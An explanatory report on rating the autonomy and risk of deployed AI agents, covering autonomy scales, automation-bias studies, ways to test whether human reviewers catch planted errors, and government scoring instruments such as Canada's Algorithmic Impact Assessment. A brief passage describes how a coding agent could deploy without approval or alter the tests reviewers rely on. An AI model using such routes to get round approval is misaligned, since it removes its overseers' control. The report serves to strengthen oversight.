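| Scale | Editing files | Deploying | Agent as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Needs no user | Needs approval | Level 4 of 5 |
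| OECD | High | Low | No single degree |
| ExxonMobil | Allowed at A3, because the shop can reverse it | Allowed at A3, because a person approves it | A3 of 5, with capability C4 |

The agent is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale because the user has nothing to do until a consequential action comes up. It is a step lower on ExxonMobil's scale because staff can reverse the edits. Zheng and colleagues similarly treat a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository, which keeps earlier versions, as reversible. The OECD's degrees depend only on consent, so the edits are at the top of its scale and the deployment is two degrees lower. None of these ratings is wrong, but a board that received "level 4" from one department and "A3" from another might conclude that the first had the riskier agent.

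Cihon and colleagues raise a related puzzle. They ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and answer that it may depend on what kind of action the approval covers. That suggests a rule for mixed cases:

1. Rate each type of action separately by the consent it needs. The OECD's degrees are the easiest to use for this.
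2. Check whether the agent could use an unguarded action to get round a guarded one. If it can, give the guarded action the higher level.
3. If the organisation needs a single level for the whole agent, use the highest one among the actions that affect people, money or live systems.

The check in step 2 is especially important for coding agents. Many companies deploy software automatically when someone changes a certain part of the repository. If the shop's agent can edit that part, it can deploy without approval, regardless of its instructions. It might also be able to alter the tests that the developer relies on before approving a deployment. If it can do neither and its working copy is properly isolated, it can affect customers only through deployments the developer has approved, so its overall autonomy is low. If its tests run against the real customer database, its autonomy is high,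 because those tests can change live records without approval. The refund agent also has high autonomy because of its small refunds and refusals.

Averaging the coding agent's two ratings would give medium autonomy, which describes neither action. Using the highest rating is cautious, but it can make an agent that rarely acts alone look the same as one that does so all day. The inventory's volume figures can correct for that. Some scorecards replace the single level with ratings on as many as twelve dimensions, but the assessor still has to determine how much the agent does without consent.

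Reversibility should have its own field, separate from the autonomy level. An organisation that lowers the autonomy level because a decision is reversible, then lowers the consequence score for the same reason, counts reversibility twice.

### How well assessors agree

Raters agree less about autonomy than the clear definitions suggest. The OECD rated its own example, a credit-scoring system, as low autonomy in its framework document and as medium autonomy, with a human on the loop, in a slide presentation (OECD, 2022). A lender could operate a scoring system either way, and the example does not specify which.

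The largest test is *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In it, 361 people made 1,831 classifications of AI systems from short descriptions, using one of four frameworks. Aiken called a result consistent if at least 65% of them chose the same level. With a version of the OECD's framework, they were consistent on autonomy for only one of seven systems, a tool that predicts drug interactions. For that tool, 76% chose medium, but the experts had chosen low.

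Participants judged impact more reliably than autonomy. In the best-performing shorter framework, they were consistent on impact for five of eight systems and on autonomy for two. The average participant matched the experts on 73% of the impact ratings and 48% of the autonomy ratings. Choosing randomly among the three levels would have matched about 33%. That framework described its autonomy levels as "action", "decision" and "perception", and did better than those with labels such as "high" and "medium". A table summarising the levels also helped. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other, so a mismatch with them was not always the participant's mistake.

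Respondents to the OECD's own consultation also often disagreed about autonomy. Among 151 complete responses covering seven systems, an average of 56% gave the same answer on autonomy and 58% on human involvement, compared with 70% on risks to human rights, which also offered three answers. Respondents agreed strongly about autonomy only for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Notes hosted by the OECD (2021) describe a smaller trial in which, for all but two systems, most of the 38 participants rated autonomy correctly. That trial counted a bare majority as success, which is a much lower bar than Aiken's.

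These results probably understate what a trained assessor can achieve. Aiken's participants were online workers in the United States who read brief descriptions and could not ask whether a person had to approve anything. The three researchers who read AutoGen code had much better information and reached a kappa of 0.65 on a similar question, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute that agreement to the information alone. Neither study measured agreement among staff rating their own organisation's agents, and Feng and colleagues report no such figure for their five roles.

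An organisation can act on the evidence with little effort by replacing "low" and "medium" with "acts only if a person agrees" and "acts unless a person objects", and putting the definitions on the same page as the form. It can also ask two people to rate the same twenty inventory entries separately. When their ratings differ, the entry often omits who can stop the action, and adding it is more useful than debating the level.

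### Whether to allow the top level

Researchers disagree about whether anyone should build agents for the top of the scale. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue against it in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that safety risks are the most serious. Feng and colleagues partly agree, saying that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases because small errors can compound over many steps when nobody intervenes.

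They still say developers might be able to justify a level 5 design in two situations. In one, the material is so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse. In the other, the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. The first claim needs evidence from trials with and without a person, and the second depends on how well the environment is isolated. Zheng and colleagues also include A5 in their scale, for uses such as unmanned manufacturing, but ask for much stronger justification and safeguards than at lower levels.

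The two sides disagree more in principle than they do about most business software. A level 5 agent plans and makes every decision, and the user can only switch it off. The refund agent pays small refunds without human involvement, but staff set its limit, approve its large payments and can take over its work. An organisation could follow Mitchell and colleagues' advice and still let AI make thousands of individual decisions a day that rate as high autonomy on the OECD's scale. It would have to justify each type of decision by its consequences.

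When an organisation does consider level 5, the main dispute is whether limits set in advance can replace a person who is able to step in. Limits work best against harms that somebody foresaw. The strongest reason to keep a person involved is that they might notice a harm nobody had imagined. That reason is much weaker if the person approves whatever appears on the screen, because the organisation has then given up human control while still recording a lower level.

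## Checking the assigned level against what happens in practice

After recording a deployment's stated level, the assessor has to find its effective level, which is the autonomy the deployment actually has, given what people do. The two levels can differ even when a person approves every case.

The shop's large refunds have low autonomy on paper. Suppose the member of staff who approves them has 1,000 proposals to review each month and reads only the agent's summary of each one. The agent is right 98% of the time, so a reviewer who approved everything unread would also be right 98% of the time. They would seldom hear about the errors, since customers rarely complain about receiving money they weren't owed. The shop would make the same payments without this reviewer, so the agent in effect decides alone.

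Approval can also lapse through a change of settings. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask before it edits a file or runs a command, or proceed without asking. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, therefore gives it a range of autonomy levels, from 1 to 4. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. In August 2026 the company replaced the user's approval with an automated check as the default on several plans. A customer on one of those plans that had not chosen its own setting could have an inventory entry that still read "developer approves each command" when this was no longer true.

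### How often reviewers catch errors

People tend to accept automated advice too readily and to discount evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors in the advice and counting how many people notice.

Anthropic ran the experiment that most closely resembles ordinary use of an approval screen. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result to support replacing such requests with its automated check, so it had a reason to welcome a low refusal rate. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and developers protecting their own work might refuse more often.

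Reviewers can work hard and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks and an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects and still felt highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not expose the problem. A log showing that a reviewer opened the files and ran the tests is therefore weak evidence of oversight.

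Most of the other recent experiments involve physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. In 48 of those decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 (64.6%). Physicians kept it in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The questions may have been harder in the cases where the wrong answer looked well supported, which could explain part of the difference. But these physicians had worked out the right answer before they saw the AI's, which reviewers using an approval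 screen are rarely asked to do.

Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in 2025, of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unaltered, and half received versions with errors planted in three of six cases. The second group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the first. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about twice as large.

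*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

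Reviewers do much better in some settings than the mammogram results suggest. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. This is not quite a catch rate, since a pathologist can reject the AI's answer and still be mistaken.

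Showing reviewers more of the AI's reasoning has a poor record as a remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned record of an agent's steps on 12 people. People using the new design found errors faster (Hedges' g, a standardised difference, of −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old design (0.85). These effect sizes are uncertain because the sample was small.

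Making it easier to disagree seems more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians that tested a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy together with a traffic-light rating of each recommendation by three other AI models. Physicians who saw both scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw the recommendations alone.

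An organisation cannot take a catch rate from someone else's experiment, because the results vary so widely. The rate seems to depend on the reviewer's expertise, the difficulty of checking and the number of earlier approvals, which differ even between teams in the same organisation.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Such policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green surveyed 40 of them for the 2021 version of the paper and concluded that people cannot do what the policies ask. He argues that the policies then legitimise flawed systems by offering reassurance without fixing anything.

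Suppose a benefits agency buys a program that often flags honest claimants as fraudulent. When critics object, the agency replies that a caseworker makes every final decision. If caseworkers nearly always follow the flag, requiring their approval does little to protect claimants, but it helps the agency adopt the program and lets it blame an employee for mistakes. Green would require the agency to justify the program before using it, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review both.

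The main reply is that much of the evidence comes from people with little reason to review carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing work like their own. The Pakistan trial is a counterexample because its participants were physicians making diagnoses, although they worked on written cases rather than with real patients.

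*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defends review but says reviewers must know that they may override the system, have trained on cases known to be wrong, and see the system's confidence and limits when they decide. It also says overriding must carry no penalty, such as a missed productivity target, and accepts that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

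The person also needs to have something to add. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination improved results where the AI alone was no better than the people.

The reply answers Green's first claim better than his second. Review can work under the right conditions, but a rule that only requires a reviewer does nothing to create those conditions, and an organisation can cite the rule even when they are absent. Assessors would therefore do well to adopt Green's demand for evidence, for companies as well as governments. Review should lower a rating only when the organisation has tested it in the deployment being rated.

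### What people do with agents at work

Experiments provide little evidence of how closely people supervise agents in their own work. The largest dataset on this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Part of the study covers 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from software that customers had built on the company's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. Anthropic's model, Claude, scored the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and judged whether a person was involved.

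Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared to involve irreversible actions. Few kinds of action combined high risk with high autonomy. Routine checks on computer systems, for example, averaged 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, so readers can learn little from the averages about agents that handle refunds or loans.

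The 73% is best read as a maximum. Anthropic checked Claude's work by hand and found that Claude was nearly always correct when it reported that no person was involved, but sometimes reported a person where there was none. Involvement "in some way" is also a much looser standard than approving each case before it takes effect. The figure could also be too low, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

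People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so an agent may have the least supervision on the work that is hardest to get right.

The other part of the study followed users of Claude Code as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

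Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in the kind of oversight. Users who approve each command have little need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, but once they let the agent run, they have to watch it and step in. Anthropic later reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions, which gives this interpretation some support. Users may be focusing on where a mistake is easier to see.

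The interruptions are weaker evidence of oversight than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), which is clearly oversight, but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions anyway. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

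Independent data suggest that users do much of their correcting after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users of Claude Code interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns but asked for corrections after about 46% of their prompts. Correcting afterwards works for code because a developer can restore an earlier version, but it would not work if an agent had already emailed a customer.

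Even if experienced users supervise their agents as well as new users do, those agents have more autonomy. A command that used to wait for consent now runs unless someone stops it, which raises the agent's autonomy from low to medium on the OECD's scale, or to high if the developer is away and cannot step in.

### Testing a deployment

An assessor can learn a lot from records the organisation already keeps. The table gives invented figures for a month of the shop's large refunds.

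| What to check | What the assessor finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Staff approve 985 of 1,000 proposals | Very little, since a perfect reviewer would approve 980 |
| Time per case | Half of the decisions take under 20 seconds; a proper check takes 3 minutes | Staff approve most proposals without a proper check |
| Overrides and their accuracy | Staff refuse 15 proposals, and a second check finds that 6 of the refusals were right | Review stops 6 errors and creates 9 |
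| Workload | Staff have 20 hours for work that needs 50 | They can check at most 400 proposals properly |
| Power to refuse | Staff may refuse, but must decide 50 cases an hour | A careful refusal puts them behind target |

A high approval rate, the figure people tend to find most alarming, needs to be compared with the agent's error rate. Approving 98% of proposals is correct if 98% of them are sound. But if the agent is wrong in 10% of cases, a 98% approval rate means that staff miss at least four fifths of the errors.

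Short review times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can compare an order, a photograph and the returns rules in a few seconds, but a reviewer who took ten minutes may have spent most of that time on a break. The assessor can find a realistic minimum by timing a colleague who does the check properly.

Overrides need checking because reviewers can make things worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes risks introduced by human intervention among those oversight should reduce. At the shop, nine customers with valid claims did not get their money because a reviewer stepped in.

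The assessor needs to know more than the agent's accuracy to work out how much of its work people should review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The assessor can best learn whether reviewers have the power to refuse by asking them when they last refused and what happened next. Their answers also help a lawyer apply the legal tests of who decides.

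None of these records shows how many errors the staff missed. Rechecking approved refunds would eventually do so, but only about 14 errors remain among the 985, and a random sample of 100 would contain one or two. The assessor can get an answer much sooner by planting errors:

1. Write false cases that resemble the agent's real mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested AI reviewers of financial summaries, used errors such as a figure from the wrong period, another company's figure and transposed digits. The shop might use a purchase date outside the returns period or an amount above the price paid.
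2. Mix them into the normal queue slowly. Fifty false cases over five months would be about 1% of what staff see. If half the cases were wrong, as in some experiments, reviewers would become suspicious and the result would be too favourable.
3. Make sure that approving a false case has no effect. Anthropic changed only the text on the testers' screens, so approval never ran the dangerous command.
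4. Tell staff that tests take place, but not when, and do not use the results to discipline individuals.
5. Count the planted errors that staff stop, and compare that with how often they refuse sound cases. Someone who refused everything would catch every error.

Suppose staff stop 15 of the 50. The catch rate is 30%, but a different 50 cases might have given a different figure. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives this range:

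(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.30), n is the number of planted errors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives (0.338 ± 0.133) / 1.077, or about 19% to 44%. The 60% catch rate assumed when the shop's exposure was first calculated is well above that range. To narrow the interval to about five points either side, the shop would need to plant roughly 320 errors. The calculation treats the 50 results as independent, so if one careless reviewer handled most of the cases, the true uncertainty is greater.

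The results are more useful when the assessor separates them by type of error. For example, staff might have caught 12 of 20 wrong amounts, which appear in the summary, but only 3 of 30 wrong purchase dates, which they have to open the order to see. Adding the purchase date to the summary would then probably help more than telling staff to be careful.

### When to raise the level

Before the test, the organisation should decide what share of errors reviewers must catch for it to say that a person really makes the decision. That share depends on the consequences of a mistake. A shop might accept 50% for refunds, while a hospital should want far more for drug doses. The assessor can then use the test result to set the effective level for a deployment whose assigned level is low.

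| What the assessor finds | Effective level on the OECD's scale |
|---|---|
| Reviewers can refuse, and the whole interval for the catch rate is above the required figure | Low, as stated |
| Reviewers stop wrong cases clearly more often than sound ones, but the interval extends below the required figure | Medium |
| Reviewers stop wrong cases no more often than sound ones, cannot refuse, or see the case only after it takes effect | High |

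The middle row is medium because these reviewers act like people with a veto, letting cases through by default and stepping in when they notice something. The shop's large refunds belong in this row. Staff stop 30% of the planted errors and refuse less than 1% of sound proposals, so they are exercising some judgement, but even the top of the interval around that 30% is below 50%. If the top had reached 60%, the assessor would still use medium until a larger test settled the matter.

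By this standard, Anthropic's testers came close to the bottom row late in their sessions. They refused about 5% of dangerous commands, while ordinary users refuse about 3% of all requests. The figures come from different groups, but a reviewer with similar rates would add almost nothing.

A program that only produces a score needs the same check, even though its stated autonomy is "none". If loan officers refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, they may be deferring to the score or reaching the same view independently. To find out which, the bank can take the files of past applicants who repaid their loans, give them false low scores, and submit them to the officers as new applications. If the officers refuse most of them, they are deferring to the score, and the program's effective level is high.

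The assessor should repeat the test when the model, the reviewers or the caseload changes. Repeating it may matter most after the model improves, because reviewers have very little reason to keep checking an agent that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

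## Scoring instruments issued by governments and regulators

An effective autonomy level shows who really makes a decision, but the assessor still has to rate the consequences of a wrong decision. Governments and regulators have published several methods for this. Canada adds up points, two Singapore authorities give assessors factors to weigh, and the European Union mainly checks whether the AI use is on a list.

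### How Canada's questionnaire works

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is worth studying because the government publishes both the scoring rules and the completed assessments. Federal departments must complete one for any system that makes administrative decisions about clients or helps officials make them. These are decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they receive a benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the requirement applies even when an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid the assessment by adding a reviewer.

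The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk. The points for the answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating; whether the clients include disadvantaged groups |
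| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities; who developed the system and who is accountable for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs; whether it changes with use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision and the business line |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income; reversibility and duration |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, accuracy and bias |

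Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation measures such as consultation, audit trails and ways for clients to appeal. A department deducts 15% from its raw score if it earns at least 80% of these points, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a system has a raw score of 48, or 28% of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points the score stays at 48, but with 62 it falls to 40.8, or 24%.

That one extra point changes the system's level. A score of 0% to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and above 75% is Level IV (very high). The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, so the result mostly reflects inherent risk, with a small allowance for controls.

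The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is sensible for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it is too lenient for risk questions, where a department that doesn't know whether it can reverse a decision gets the same score as one that knows it can. The rule does less damage in the first assessment, at the start of the design phase, than in the second, which the department completes just before launch and publishes.

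Adding up points also lets mild answers in one area offset severe ones in another. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question would score 52 points on those questions, and if it scored nothing elsewhere, its total would be 31%, or Level II. No real system would have such lopsided answers, but one that does grave harm using little personal data could still be rated too low for the harm it does.

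### What each level requires

The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. The table summarises four of them from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, so a department should check the current wording.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
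|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | None required | None required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

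The largest change comes between Levels II and III. From Level III up, a person has to make the final decision. Departments must also train staff at those levels, but the directive does not require them to measure how many errors the staff catch.

Adopting the required safeguards does not lower the level. If it did, a department could add a reviewer because the risk was high, then remove the reviewer because the risk had become low.

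### One assessment from answers to level

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model used in employment insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. New information about an old claim can change what the claimant should have received, and the department gets about 300,000 such cases a year. The model predicts whether recalculating the claim would raise the benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department closes the cases where the model predicts no change and gives the others priority. Staff check a random sample of the closed cases, and an officer recalculates a claim if the claimant asks about it.

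| Answers | Points |
|---|---|
| Without the system, the department could not deliver the service in time or efficiently | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| Automation is partial, supporting an officer | 2 |
| Effects are reversible (1) and brief (1) | 2 |
| Little to no impact on rights, dignity, health, income or the environment (1 each) | 5 |
| The system uses personal information (4) in decisions about the same people (2) | 6 |
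| It combines several data sources (4) and connects to other IT systems (4) | 8 |
| Security classification of the data, and who controls and collected it | 4 |
| **Raw impact score** | **30** |

The department also earned 29 mitigation points. Its published results omit the maximum scores, but an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. If those maximums applied, the department earned 63% of the mitigation points, too few for the deduction, and its final score was 24%, which matches the Level I rating on the published form. Level I allowed the department to close claims without direct human involvement, peer review or notice to the claimants.

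Three more points would have raised the model's score to 33 out of 126, or 26%, and put it in Level II. The department would then have needed an expert review and a plain-language notice. It answered that its clients are not particularly vulnerable, which is debatable for people who have lost their jobs. Answering "yes" might have added the three points, but the form shows points only for the answers chosen.

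It could also have returned to Level I without changing anything about its clients. Eight more mitigation points would have brought it to 37 out of 46, and the deduction would have cut its score from 33 to 28, which is 22% of the maximum. Some of the points it missed were for record-keeping, such as linking the steps in the system's logic to the relevant legislation. These records are worth keeping, but they do not make an unemployed person less vulnerable to an underpayment.

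The Level I rating seems too low for what the model does. Of the 30 points, 18 came from questions about data and only one from the effect on claimants' income. Yet the department's worst case is that the model wrongly marks someone who is owed a higher benefit as "no change". The department called this effect reversible, but it can be reversed only if somebody notices the error. Claimants who don't know they were underpaid have no reason to ask, so many errors would last until a spot check happened to find them.

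The department says the model correctly identifies unchanged claims at a rate of 90%. If this means nine in ten closures are right, then 10,000 of every 100,000 are wrong, and some of those claimants are owed money. If it means the model finds nine in ten of the claims that need no change, the figure doesn't measure how many closures are wrong. The form doesn't score the number of decisions, so the level would be the same for 300 cases a year as for 300,000.

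There are also signs that nobody checked the form carefully. The department justified its low ratings on reversibility, rights and dignity with the same two sentences about reducing the backlog. It said the system connects to other IT systems, then claimed a mitigation point for using information in a closed system with no such connections. It described the automation as partial, although no officer looks at most of the cases the model closes. Those closures have high autonomy on the OECD's scale.

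### Who checks the score

These problems are hard to prevent when an organisation scores itself. Under the directive, the official responsible for the assessment is normally the assistant deputy minister whose programme will use the system. A higher score means more work for that official, who from Level III also needs a superior's permission to operate the system. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that Canada's process relies on self-assessment, as do similar tools from Dubai and Ghana.

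Whether a project must be peer reviewed depends on its score. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that only projects at Levels II to IV must have a review. A department that rates its system too low, at Level I, can therefore skip review by the expert most likely to point out the mistake.

Readers cannot tell from published assessments how many systems departments failed to assess, because unassessed systems have no entry. Finding them requires a separate list of every automated system in use. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, participants in a 2022 government consultation asked for such a public register, along with stronger oversight and better assessments. If the register recorded launch dates, readers could also identify assessments that departments finished late.

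A large share of Level I and II results would be similarly hard to interpret. It could mean that departments mostly automate minor decisions, or that they score themselves generously. An independent assessor would have to rescore a sample of the systems to tell the difference. The employment insurance form is only one case, but it suggests that rescoring would be worthwhile.

The government has acknowledged several weaknesses. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's problems. The 2023 text requires departments to publish the assessment and at least a summary of any peer review before launch. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* reports that Secretariat staff have called the tool a work in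 progress.

The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the June 2025 amendments as strengthening senior accountability, testing and monitoring, with more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. The scoring reflects part of this change. Questions about the system and algorithm now supply 19% of the possible raw score, up from 5% in the earlier version. The share for impact fell slightly, from 33% to 31%, even though the questionnaire grew.

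The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes what may be a more useful change. Departments would record complaints, unexpected effects and every time a person overrode the system, then use those records to find and fix problems. They would also send the Secretariat a summary before launch, and peer reviewers would examine the assessment as well as the system. If departments also published how many decisions each system made, outsiders could start to test whether Level III systems go wrong more often, or more seriously, than Level I systems.

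### What Singapore asks assessors to weigh

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, proposed a method that does not assign fixed points in a November 2025 consultation on AI risk management. Financial institutions would judge how much each use of AI matters by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. Impact concerns the harm to customers and the institution if the AI fails. Complexity concerns how hard the technology is to understand and test. Reliance includes how much the institution lets the AI do without people.

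Reliance is the most valuable of these for assessing delegated decisions. To rate it, an assessor has to find out what the loan officers do with the bank's credit score, which could look harmless on a form that covered only autonomy and complexity.

The other Singapore authority, IMDA, gives more detail in its framework for agents. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a summary by a company that sells AI assessments, lists version 1.5, from June 2026, as the latest edition. An organisation using the framework multiplies likelihood by impact to estimate risk, then compares the risk with the expected benefit. It considers how much error the field can tolerate, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, how autonomous the agent is, and how complex the task is. It should also ask whether ordinary software with fixed steps would do the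 job better.

IMDA's advice on permissions is stricter than anything in Canada's scoring rules. An agent should have only the access it needs, and never more than the person who authorised it has. The systems the agent uses should enforce those limits. For example, the shop's payment system could reject unapproved refunds over £100.

IMDA treats irreversibility as a reason to require approval, even when the risk otherwise seems low. Its examples are deleting data, communicating with people outside the organisation and making payments. Read literally, this would require a person to approve every refund and email the shop's agent sends. However, IMDA also advises organisations to match the amount of approval to the risk and not to review everything. The shop could reasonably keep its £100 limit, but it should record why it accepts the risk below that amount.

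IMDA wants the agent to stop if nobody is available to approve an action. This is a good rule to copy because some AutoGen agents can carry on without a reply.

The weakness of both Singapore methods is that two careful assessors can weigh the same factors differently. One might rate the refund agent as medium risk because each payment is small, while the other rates it as high risk because it handles thousands of refusals that nobody reviews. They can use the list of factors to identify what they disagree about, but not to resolve it.

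### Lists of uses and the gaps they leave

The EU AI Act depends much less on an assessor's judgement. It bans some uses, puts strict duties on a list of high-risk ones, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Apart from the exemptions in Article 6(3), a system's category depends on its use. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list. The shop's refund agent is not, and would stay off it even if the shop raised the agent's limit from £100 to £10,000 and dismissed the staff who review large payments.

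How a high-risk system is used also determines who must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers the system's effects on the people it is used on. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, explains that the duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or assess insurance risk. The duty was to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

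The duty on credit and insurance firms does not cover fraud detection, even though wrongly flagging an honest applicant as a fraudster may lead a lender to refuse a loan, just as a low credit score may. CECU also describes the assessment as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. The list prevents a lender from using a score to avoid the high-risk category, but it does not stop the lender from writing a superficial assessment.

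Bank supervisors in the United States define the scope of their guidance by type of technology. The Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk covers losses and bad decisions caused by incorrect or misused models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) reports that SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, two of the guidance documents, explicitly exclude generative and agentic AI. This is plausible for SR 26-2, which dates from 2026, but hard to accept for SR 11-7, which was issued in 2011, long before such agents existed.

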